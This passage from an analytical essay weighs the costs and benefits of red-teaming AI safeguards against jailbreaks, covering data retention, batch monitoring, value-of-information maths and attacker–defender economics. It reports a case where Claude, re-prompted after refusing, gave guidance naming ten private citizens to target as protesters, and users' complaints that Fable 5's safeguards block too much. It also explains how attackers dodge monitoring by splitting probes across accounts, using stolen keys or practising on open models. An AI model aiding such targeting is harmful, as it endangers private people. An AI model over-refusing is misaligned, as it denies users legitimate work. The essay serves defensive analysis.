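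Bans didn't stop distillation quickly either. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and soon switched to a second pool after it banned the first. By contrast, it says Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less protected.

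All these accounts come from Anthropic, which can describe only the misuse it noticed. The accounts include some failures. In one surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report on potential protesters in China, but the user prompted it again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

### Thirty days of records

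A developer can't learn from a probe after deleting it. Many business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards prompts and the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers still check each request, but nobody can later compare it with the others. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

This is why Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule changed things only for businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system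 has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven. The 30-day retention period therefore matters most for requests that nothing flagged at the time, including successful jailbreaks, which a developer most needs to find.

The rule has been expensive, although Anthropic gives no dollar figure. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but expected it to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. The quotation appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Researchers also lost some test results, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests,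 declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 when Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The data stays on the customer's computers, or is stored on OpenAI's and encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When automated checks find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cautioned that outsiders couldn't verify the central claim until OpenAI published the technical details.

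Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks run over a rolling window of requests and send warnings to the customer's security staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, but eligible customers could use Fable models without it while they waited for the new system. The classifiers still checked these customers' requests, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption.

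These systems protect customers' privacy, but the developer probably learns less from them about new jailbreaks. A warning that identifies a type of misuse may justify a ban, but it doesn't include the prompt, so the developer can't repair the safeguard until the customer agrees to share the prompt. Customers whose passwords were stolen have good reason to agree, but customers who are themselves the attackers don't, which may be one reason to limit who is eligible.

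### Judging requests together

UK AISI's main advice after its automated attack was to monitor traffic in batches, because a safeguard that checks one interaction at a time can't detect a suspicious series. OpenAI had described a similar approach in an October 2025 report on misuse. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

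Some harmful projects contain no request that looks harmful. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

Monitoring several requests together can also spare honest users from investigation. Suppose a classifier blocks half of an attacker's requests and 5% of an honest chemist's, and that there are 1,000 such chemists for every attacker. If the developer investigates everyone with at least one block in 20 requests, it will investigate about 640 chemists for each attacker. If it waits for five blocks in 20, it will still catch 99% of attackers and investigate only two or three chemists for each attacker.

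The second rule fails if the attacker sends each of the 20 requests from a different account, since no account then reaches five blocks. The developer has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic uses metadata to do this, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, so that it can ban them all. Earlier bans can help. Anthropic found that one account, which had drafted a grant application on poxviruses, shared internet connections with a group of accounts already banned. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using that one account, so a pattern in its traffic might not belong to any one person.

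Stolen access is even harder to deal with. One hacker in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only other customers' stolen access keys, and mixed the requests in with the owners' ordinary traffic. Cutting off a stolen key stops the attacker but also interrupts the customer's business.

The longer the record of blocks goes back, the more slowly an attacker must probe to avoid being noticed. If five blocks in 30 days triggered an investigation, an attacker could make only four blocked probes per account every 30 days without triggering one. At that rate, 500 blocked probes would take more than ten years with one account, but less than two months with 100.

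Classifiers and monitoring strengthen each other. If each blocked probe carries a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker who needs 100 blocked probes has a 37% chance of keeping the account. If a better classifier doubles the number needed, the chance of keeping the account is squared and falls to 13%. Anthropic described roughly this goal for Fable 5, saying it wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough for it to detect them before anyone used them at scale.

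An attacker can avoid much of this by practising on another model first. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can probe it any number of times without leaving a record with any developer. If 490 of the 500 probes happen there and only ten reach the real target, the attacker again has a 90% chance of keeping the account.

Practicing on another model helps an attacker only if the method still works on the target. None of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could try to adapt them, but would have to test the changes on the target itself, where the developer could watch.

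## How much testing is worth paying for

A developer can nearly always buy another round of red-teaming before it releases a model. Whether it should depends on what the round costs and what the developer would do with the result. Decision analysts put a figure on the result by calculating its value of information, which is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something rather than before. If $a$ is a possible decision, $U_a$ its payoff and $x$ the result of the test, the value is

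$$V = E_x\left[\max_a E(U_a \mid x)\right] - \max_a E(U_a).$$

The first term is the average payoff if the developer sees the result and then picks the best option. The second is the highest average payoff it can get if it chooses now. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, analysts typically measure this value in money when the decision maker is risk-neutral. Otherwise, they use the gain in expected utility or the most the decision maker should pay for the information.

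Information has no value in this sense if it could not change a decision. In an example from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, an investor consults an expert who can predict the market perfectly. If the expert predicts a rise, the investor gains nothing from the prediction, having planned to buy the same risky stock anyway. The prediction is valuable if the expert predicts a fall, because the investor then moves to a savings account instead.

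Testing a model's safeguards can help a developer in two ways. If the testers find a jailbreak, the developer can fix it. If they find nothing, the developer may be confident enough to launch a model that it would otherwise have delayed or restricted. Testing is a waste of money if, whatever the testers report, the developer would fix nothing and launch on the same day.

### One more round before launch

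Take an invented example. A red team offers to search a model for universal jailbreaks for $100,000, shortly before launch. The developer makes these estimates:

- There is a 0.4 chance that the model has a universal jailbreak that people could find.
- If it does, the red team has a 0.5 chance of finding it.
- A repair has a 0.8 chance of working.
- Without a repair, there is a 0.1 chance that an attacker would use the jailbreak.
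- The attacker would then do $20 million of harm.

The expected benefit of finding and repairing the jailbreak is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$320{,}000.$$

The search is worth buying because its expected benefit exceeds its $100,000 cost by $220,000. The first four numbers multiply to 0.016, so the developer would break even if the harm were $6.25 million ($100,000 / 0.016).

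There is an 80% chance that the red team finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a jailbreak exists then falls from 0.4 to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6} = 0.25.$$

The null result only halves the odds, from 2:3 to 1:3, because the search misses half of what it looks for. A null result from a search that caught 95% of jailbreaks would divide the odds by 20. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move belief, for a given testing budget.

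If a second round also had a 0.5 chance of finding whatever the first one missed, its expected benefit would be $200,000. If each round kept finding nothing, a third would be worth about $114,000 and a fourth about $62,000, so the developer should stop after three. In practice it should probably stop sooner or hire different testers, since the flaws left after a search tend to be harder to find.

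### When a null result changes the decision

So far the developer has only had to decide whether to fix what the testers find. Suppose it could also restrict the model to vetted customers, which would remove the risk entirely but lose some sales.

If it launches without the test, the expected harm is $0.4 \times 0.1 \times \$20$ million, or $800,000. After a null result the figure is $500,000. After a find and a repair it is $400,000, because the repair might not have worked. The developer compares each figure with the cost of restricting the model:

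| Cost of restricting | Without the test | After a null result | After a repair | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | Launch | Launch | Launch | $320,000 |
| $600,000 | Restrict | Launch | Launch | $120,000 |
| $450,000 | Restrict | Restrict | Launch | $10,000 |
| $300,000 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | $0 |

In the top row, the developer was going to launch anyway, so a null result is worth nothing and all the value comes from repairs. In the second row, a null result leads the developer to launch, which saves it $100,000. A null result occurs 80% of the time, so it accounts for $80,000 of the $120,000. In the other two rows, restricting the model is so cheap that the search isn't worth its price. With these numbers, the developer should buy the search only if restricting the model would cost more than $580,000.

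Even a search certain to find any jailbreak has a maximum value. If restricting the model costs $600,000, that maximum is $440,000, so the developer should turn down any search that costs more.

A repair may also delay the launch. Once the testers have found a jailbreak, the expected harm of launching without a repair is $2 million, because the developer knows the jailbreak exists. The repair reduces this to $400,000, so it is worth waiting for unless the delay costs more than $1.6 million. A delay that costs $500,000 would reduce the value of the search by $100,000, because the delay happens only one time in five.

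### False positives and leaks

The calculation so far leaves out the harm a repair does to honest users and the chance that the testers' findings leak. For the developer that will launch in any case, suppose the repair blocks enough harmless requests to cost $300,000. Suppose also that a jailbreak has a 5% chance of leaking once the testers find it, and that someone who obtains it has a 50% chance of using it to do $20 million of harm through another company's model. The expected harm from leaks is then $500,000 for each jailbreak found.

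The search has a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak, so its net benefit is

$$0.2 \times (\$1.6\text{m} - \$0.3\text{m} - \$0.5\text{m}) - \$0.1\text{m} = \$60{,}000.$$

The break-even harm rises from $6.25 million to about $14.5 million. A second round after a null result would now barely pay for itself.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges, like the other numbers, are invented, but they are wider for inputs that a real developer would know less about.

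| Input | Value used | Range | Net benefit over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | $20 million | $2 million to $200 million | −$138,000 to $2,040,000 |
| Chance that an attacker uses the jailbreak | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | −$228,000 to $1,340,000 |
| Chance of a leak | 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | $160,000 to −$240,000 |
| Cost of false positives | $300,000 | $0 to $1 million | $120,000 to −$80,000 |
| Chance that the repair works | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | −$60,000 to $120,000 |
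| Chance that a jailbreak exists | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −$20,000 to $140,000 |
| Chance that the search finds it | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −$20,000 to $140,000 |

The value of searching for a jailbreak depends most on how much harm it could cause, and next on the chance that an attacker would have used it. If the chance of a leak is above 8%, the search costs more than it is worth.

An input can have a wide range and still not be worth investigating. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* recommends a more direct measure, the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the most that anyone could gain from further research on one input. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm would be $2 million and a 10% chance that it would be $182 million, which averages $20 million. If it could find out which, it would skip the search when the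 harm was $2 million, avoiding a $138,000 loss 90% of the time. Knowing the harm would therefore be worth about $124,000, more than the price of the search. If the chance that a jailbreak exists were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, finding out which would be worth only $10,000.

This is awkward for developers, because red-teaming gives them information about the inputs at the bottom of the table. It can show whether a jailbreak exists and whether a fix holds, but they learn little from it about how much harm an attacker would do or how many attackers there are.

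### The 37% rule

Economists have a general model for deciding how much to spend on security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm with some information to protect. An attack comes with probability $t$, succeeds with probability $v$ and costs the firm $\lambda$. They write $L = t\lambda$, so the expected loss is $vL$. If the firm spends $z$ on extra security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to $S(z,v)$, and the firm's expected net benefit is

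$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

A firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar. For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb study, the best amount to spend is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

A simple case shows where $1/e$ comes from. Suppose each dollar removes the same proportion $c$ of the risk that remains, so that $S = ve^{-cz}$. The best amount to spend is then $z^* = \ln(cvL)/c$. As a share of the expected loss, with $y = cvL$, this is

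$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{\ln y}{y},$$

which is highest at $y = e$, where it equals $1/e$. If security is very effective, the firm needs to buy only a little. If it is very ineffective, most of it isn't worth buying. The share is highest in between.

In the jailbreak example, $v$ is 0.4, $t$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is $20 million. The expected loss is $800,000, so the rule gives a maximum of about $294,000. The developer in the first version of the example would pay for up to three rounds and stop early if one found something, so it would spend $250,000 on average, or 31% of the expected loss.

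Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable systems may not be the best ones to spend on. In one of their two families, spending is less effective the more vulnerable the system already is. In their example, a firm should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success or more than about a 70% chance. Similarly, a developer whose model anyone can jailbreak might do better to restrict it than to pay for another round of testing. But in the other family, the optimal spending keeps rising with vulnerability, and nobody has measured which family better describes AI safeguards.

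### Where the rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their conditions. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing functions that meet the conditions but put optimal spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one smoothness requirement, optimal spending came close to 100%.

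A firm can sometimes justify spending nearly as much on testing as its expected loss. Suppose spending $700,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $800,000, with each dollar reducing the loss by the same amount. Each dollar would then save about $1.14, so the firm should spend all $700,000, or 87.5% of the expected loss.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives a condition under which the 37% limit does hold, a result that Baryshnikov and Lelarge proved independently. The function $S$ has to be log-convex, which means that each dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Repeated searching with one method should meet this condition. If the search finds each flaw at its own constant rate, and the risks from different flaws add up, the remaining risk is a sum of decaying exponentials, which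 is always log-convex.

Repairs are less likely to satisfy it, because a half-rebuilt classifier blocks nothing. Some of the cost also comes before any benefit. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Gordon and Loeb assume there are no such fixed costs, but calculate that a fixed cost of $F$ would raise the best share of the expected loss to spend by $F/vL$. For example, a $200,000 set-up cost would add 25 percentage points if the expected loss were $800,000.

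They also treat the chance of an attack as given, whereas real attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* lets the attacker invest too, and finds that the defender's best spending is generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in bursts, as might happen after someone posts a working jailbreak online. The 37% figure is therefore a reasonable check on a budget for repeated searches, but a poor reason to refuse a large repair.

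### Harm that nobody can price

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their model because they assume the firm cares only about average outcomes, which they consider unrealistic when a loss would be immense. Yet catastrophes are the main reason developers test their safeguards against requests about biological weapons.

Entering a very large number for the harm doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on a guess about how likely an attacker is to use the jailbreak. Suppose the harm is $100 billion and the other inputs stay the same. If the chance of use is 1 in 10,000, the search is worth $1.6 million, 16 times its price. If it is 1 in 10 million, the search is worth $1,600. No developer has evidence that could distinguish these two cases. More testing of the usual kind may not help much. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with what they would need to show and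 found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

People can still use the calculation to find out what they disagree about. Someone who opposes the $100,000 search in the first example has to believe that the harm is below $6.25 million or that one of the probabilities is too high, and others can then ask why.

### Losses that fall on other people

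In the Gordon–Loeb model, $\lambda$ is the loss to the firm. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. If the developer bore 10% of the $20 million, through lost customers and legal costs, the search would be worth $32,000 to the developer and $320,000 to society. The developer wouldn't buy it, because the search would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least 31% of the harm.

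Other developers also benefit from testing if they hear about the jailbreaks it finds, but the company that paid for it has no reason to count that benefit. It also has little reason to count the damage when someone uses a leaked jailbreak on a competitor's model. Leaving out that damage makes testing look better to the company than it is, but in the example this matters less than ignoring 90% of the harm.

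False positives also cost outsiders, because researchers who can't use a model lose more than the fee they would have paid for it. A developer that ignores these losses can test too little and block too much. Suppose that restricting a model would cost its users $1 million but the developer only $300,000 in sales. By the earlier table, the developer would restrict the model without testing it, although a test would be worth $320,000 if the users' losses counted. Anthropic reports that many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad.

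### Making the developer count the harm

An alternative to pricing the harm is to set a threshold for acceptable risk, as Clymer and colleagues do in their example of a safety case. In the invented example, the chance that somebody uses a jailbreak to cause harm is 4% before testing. If the developer may launch only when this chance is below 1%, it needs three null results in a row, which cost $300,000. Null results then always matter, because the launch depends on them. But somebody has to choose the 1%, and that choice depends on an unstated judgement about how bad the harm would be. Testing also can't show that a very strict threshold has been met. A threshold of one in a million would take 17 null results in a row, each from a search with an even chance of finding a jailbreak that all the others had missed.

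Governments can also require outside testing, so that a developer can't skip a search just because others get the benefit. This works only if the outside testers are good enough to find serious flaws. A weak mandatory search costs money and barely changes the odds that a serious flaw remains.

Liability would make the developer pay for the harm and let it decide how much to test. With full liability, the search in the example would be worth the full $320,000 to the developer. But a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. If victims could prove it in one case out of four, the developer would expect to pay $5 million instead of $20 million, and the search would again not be worth buying. No company can pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective for the largest harms.

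A developer can also aim to make attacks unprofitable. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks by their return, so a defender should try to raise the cost of an attack high enough to deter them instead of seeking perfect robustness. In the notation used earlier for what a jailbreak is worth, an attacker with a single target gives up when

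$$K > (s_J - s_A)\,v,$$

where $K$ is the cost of the jailbreak, $s_J - s_A$ is what it adds to the chance of success, and $v$ is now the attacker's payoff. If a jailbreak raises the chance of a $50,000 ransom by 10 percentage points, it is worth $5,000. FAR.AI's estimate of $206 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 wouldn't deter that attacker, but a cost of $6,000 would.

This gives the developer a target it can measure without estimating the cost of a catastrophe. It works best against criminals who want money and can use a jailbreak only a few times. The same jailbreak used on 100 victims would be worth $500,000, and someone who wants to kill people may not care about the financial return.

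### What laws and developers' promises require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its protections work. Neither law sets a minimum amount of testing, so developers must decide when to stop.

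Anthropic made several commitments to the US government after the Fable 5 suspension. For models that push the frontier forward in areas relevant to national security, it promises to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the repaired safeguards so officials can test them independently. It will also provide computing power for government testing, which makes searching for jailbreaks less expensive for the testers. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are.

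Anthropic wants the industry to agree on a voluntary testing standard and governments to then write the rules into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would remove one reason to test too little, since a company that now pays for more testing than its competitors bears the extra cost alone.

The commitments do not include a promise to hold a model back if government testers break its safeguards. The tests can lead to repairs, but Anthropic decides whether they affect the launch, unless the government forces the decision by other means, as it did in June.

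## Whether testing favours the attacker or the defender

Paying to find and fix jailbreaks makes sense only if it leaves attackers worse off. According to an old argument in software security, it may hardly affect them, no matter how much the defender spends.

### Ten thousand bugs and the one that got away

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines an unequal contest between an attacker, Paddy, and a defender, Brian. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can search for bugs for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs first. He has the full source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and can do 10 million hours of testing a year.

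Anderson supposes that the software has a million bugs and that a tester takes an average of a billion hours to come across any particular one. Someone who will settle for any bug therefore finds one every 1,000 hours. After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian about 10,000. The chance that Brian's 10,000 include Paddy's is only

$$1 - e^{-10^7/10^9} \approx 1\%.$$

In Anderson's paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but this would take ten times as many hours as Anderson allows him. The paper's inputs therefore favour the attacker more than its printed results do. Anderson also expects Brian to have found Paddy's bug after ten years. With these inputs, the chance would still be below 10%, and Paddy would have found nine more bugs by then. Brian would need 300 years for a 95% chance.

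Anderson considers three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy, the attacker, just needs 100 helpers. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might. Third, the developer could make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely, though Anderson doubts that software companies would accept this, because it makes applications harder to write.

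A classifier is a little like the third way out because it is smaller than the model it guards, but nobody can check it line by line, and it has to recognise a harmful request in any wording. The second way out is more promising for AI safeguards, but it has to remove far more than half of the flaws to help much. If a new compiler removed half of all the bugs, Paddy would need 2,000 hours to find one instead of 1,000.

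### A hundred families or a million flaws

Suppose that jailbreaks fall into 100 families, that a search is equally likely to turn up any of them, and that each repair closes a whole family. The attacker has a jailbreak from one family. After the developer has made 50 random finds, some of them repeats, the chance that the repairs have closed the attacker's family is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

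If there are instead a million separate flaws and each repair closes one, the chance is 0.005%.

An attacker who loses one method can look for another, so it also matters how much longer the next search takes:

| | 100 equal families | A million separate flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 50 finds have closed the attacker's method | 39.5% | 0.005% |
| Finds needed for a 95% chance | About 300 | About 3 million |
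| Attacker's next search after 50 repairs | 1.7 times as long | No noticeable change |
| Attacker's next search after 300 repairs | About 20 times as long | No noticeable change |

Real families won't be equally easy to find, and this helps the defender at first. If ten of the 100 families account for 90% of what any searcher finds, fifty finds would have a 90% chance of closing the attacker's family, because both sides usually come across the same ten. The attacker's next search would take about ten times as long. After that, the defender's progress would be slow, because testers seldom find the remaining families either.

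It is unclear whether jailbreaks fall into a small number of families or many. Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between their random search and their expert, which at first seems to favour a small number.

However, the correlation is weak evidence for that. It compares only ten pairs of model and subject, five for Grok 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the agreement may reflect only that Grok is easier to jailbreak. The expert and the random search also used the same 67 building blocks, so neither could have found a method outside them. Most importantly, a "weak point" here is a whole subject on which a model's safeguards fail. Two searchers would agree that a model is weaker on chemistry than on biology whether it had few flaws in chemistry or many.

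Their results for individual techniques are more informative. The expert relied on a small set of building blocks, and the five that the expert favoured most relative to the random search all raised the success rate. Some techniques helped on both models and in most subjects, while others helped in one setting but had no effect or lowered the success rate in another. So at least some flaws seem to come in families. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* goes further and claims that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. This claim is partly circular, because a search assembled mostly from published techniques will mostly find known classes.

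Grok's recent history suggests that a repair may not block a whole family of jailbreaks. The expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. If xAI had blocked the methods themselves, they should have stopped working in chemistry too. xAI seems to have protected biology specifically, though it may have changed several things between the two versions.

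### How often two people find the same flaw

Software researchers have argued for years about how many flaws there are, and they can measure this by rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. If rediscovery is common, attackers and defenders are drawing from a small pool of flaws, and a repair is likely to remove one that an attacker already has or would soon find. Nobody seems to have applied this measure to jailbreaks.

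In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, recount. If nobody else would have found a flaw, reporting it prevents no attacks, while the patch shows criminals how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose there is a chance $r$ that an attacker would have found the flaw, that this would have caused harm $H$, and that releasing the patch causes harm $D$. Reporting the flaw pays only if

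$$rH > D.$$

If a flaw has a 1% chance of being rediscovered, the harm prevented has to be 100 times the harm caused. Andy Ozment replied to Rescorla with data from Microsoft's security bulletins, where the company credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws. At that rate, about 12.5 times is enough.

The term $D$ is much smaller for a hosted AI model, because the developer repairs it for every customer at once. It isn't zero, since the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model. Still, Rescorla's doubt applies less to hosted models than to the software he was writing about.

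Herr and colleagues later collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 2 of 57 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had been reported twice. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

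These figures don't fit Anderson's assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find. The Chrome records contain 195 flaws with duplicate reports, which implies about 1,800 flaws in total and at least 2,000 reports. If each of 2,000 reports had described a flaw drawn at random from a million, only about two pairs would have matched.

Some of the overlap arises because researchers use the same tools and follow one another's work. People who run the same tool tend to find the same flaws. Google runs a large automated testing system on Chrome, and Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered if both that system and an outsider found it. When a report exposes one weak component, other researchers also look there. Attackers can use the same tools and read the same reports, however, so this overlap may still help a developer predict what attackers will find.

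*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, found a lower rate for flaws that had been kept secret. It analysed more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public patch when a private group found them. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that flaws were no more likely to be short-lived if they were severe or in more widely available programs.

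Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including the software's own maker, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that their one group already had and outsiders then publicly disclosed. Ablon and Bogart's figure would leave out a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly notes that how often such flaws become public isn't quite what worries critics of government secrecy, and cautions that the dataset is small and perhaps unusual.

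The flaws probably differed too. The private group had turned its flaws into working exploits, whereas some of those in the Harvard data may be hard to exploit. More people find easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that outsiders rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. The length of the search can't explain the gap between the two datasets, because Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch came out, which lowers their figure.

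A bounty hunter who reports a jailbreak therefore resembles the people in the Harvard data, while a criminal who keeps one resembles RAND's private group. The lower rate, 5.7% a year, is more relevant to a developer worried about skilled, secretive attackers. At that rate, most of the jailbreaks such attackers keep would remain usable and undiscovered by anyone else for years, unless the developer happened to change the safeguard for another reason.

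Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017) point out in a joint conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that a low rediscovery rate may mean either that flaws are so dense that repairing one gives little protection, or that they are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to find them. The time a search takes can help distinguish these cases. UK AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours, so the flaws were dense for people with their skill and access, but they were rare for FAR.AI's random search, which found none.

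A developer could test whether jailbreaks come from a few families or many separate flaws by counting duplicates among the jailbreaks reported to it. Fifty independent finds make 1,225 pairs. If there were 100 equally likely families, about 12 of those pairs would match, but with a million separate flaws there would almost certainly be no matches. Anthropic's published bounty results include the number of high-risk findings but not how many used the same method. That count would be more informative about the value of repairs than another thousand hours of unsuccessful searching.

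### Where each side has the advantage

Anderson's Brian has more hours than Paddy but otherwise works in much the same way. An AI developer has advantages that Brian lacks. Its testers can see which layer stopped an attack and why, and it keeps records of what attackers have tried. It can also learn from bounty hunters, contractors and governments at the same time, provided that it has the staff to deal with what they send. (Anderson expects Brian to find so many bugs that Microsoft would stop reading his reports.)

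The defender's largest advantage may be that the provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers can use known software flaws against organisations that are slow to install patches, but a hosted model leaves no customers on the old version. An update may also stop a jailbreak that an attacker has been saving from working, even if nobody reported it.

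The attacker can choose when to attack. A new model is probably most exposed in its first days, before outsiders have had time to report flaws, and Amazon's researchers needed only two days to report a jailbreak of Fable 5. The attacker can also choose which task to attempt and only needs a method that works for that task, while the developer has to defend against all of them.

Attackers can choose the model as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race. An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, until they give up, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that complies. If ten capable models each had an independent 90% chance of resisting, all ten would resist only about 35% of the time.

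This reduces the value of red-teaming a well-protected model, but doesn't remove it, because models differ in what they can do. Take an attacker who stands to gain $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success without AI. Suppose a weakly protected model raises that to 15% and costs $206 to jailbreak, while the most capable model raises it to 25%. The weak model is worth

$$0.05 \times \$50{,}000 - \$206 = \$2{,}294$$

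to the attacker, and the strong one $7,500 less the cost of jailbreaking it. If that cost is above $5,206, the attacker does better with the weak model.

The strong model's developer has then cut the chance of a successful attack from 25% to 15%. Further testing of its own model can't lower the chance to 10%, because the last five percentage points depend on the other company. If the weaker model caught up in capability without better safeguards, repairs to the strong model would no longer protect anyone from this attacker. A few thousand dollars spent on testing the weakest capable model might then prevent more harm than a few million spent on the strongest.

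### Once the weights are public

A developer can fix safeguards centrally only if no one else runs the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware without the company's classifiers or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Davies reports that safeguards have made "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights directly.

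If red-teamers find a flaw after a model's weights are released, the company can release a better version, but it can't recall the old one, and attackers have good reason to keep using it. The company also can't ban users, and it has no logs that could reveal new attacks. Nearly all the value of testing an open model's safeguards therefore comes before release, when a bad result can still change what the company publishes. Later tests can only inform the next release or show hospitals and software companies what attackers can now do.

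FAR.AI's own work shows how available such help already is. To build their test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, to write harmful requests and answer them. It answered each of the 360 requests ten times, and the researchers turned the answers that complied into marking schemes for the companies' models. They also used open models to rate the requests, because closed ones often refused.

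Those answers may have been wrong or incomplete, since the researchers graded them for compliance, not accuracy. But a model that anyone can download had already attempted every question that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to answer. For questions like these, a closed model's safeguards deny attackers only the improvement its answer would offer over the open model's. That improvement may be large for the hardest biology and very small for routine cyberattacks, where the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came close to an earlier Claude model.

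### Who gains from publication

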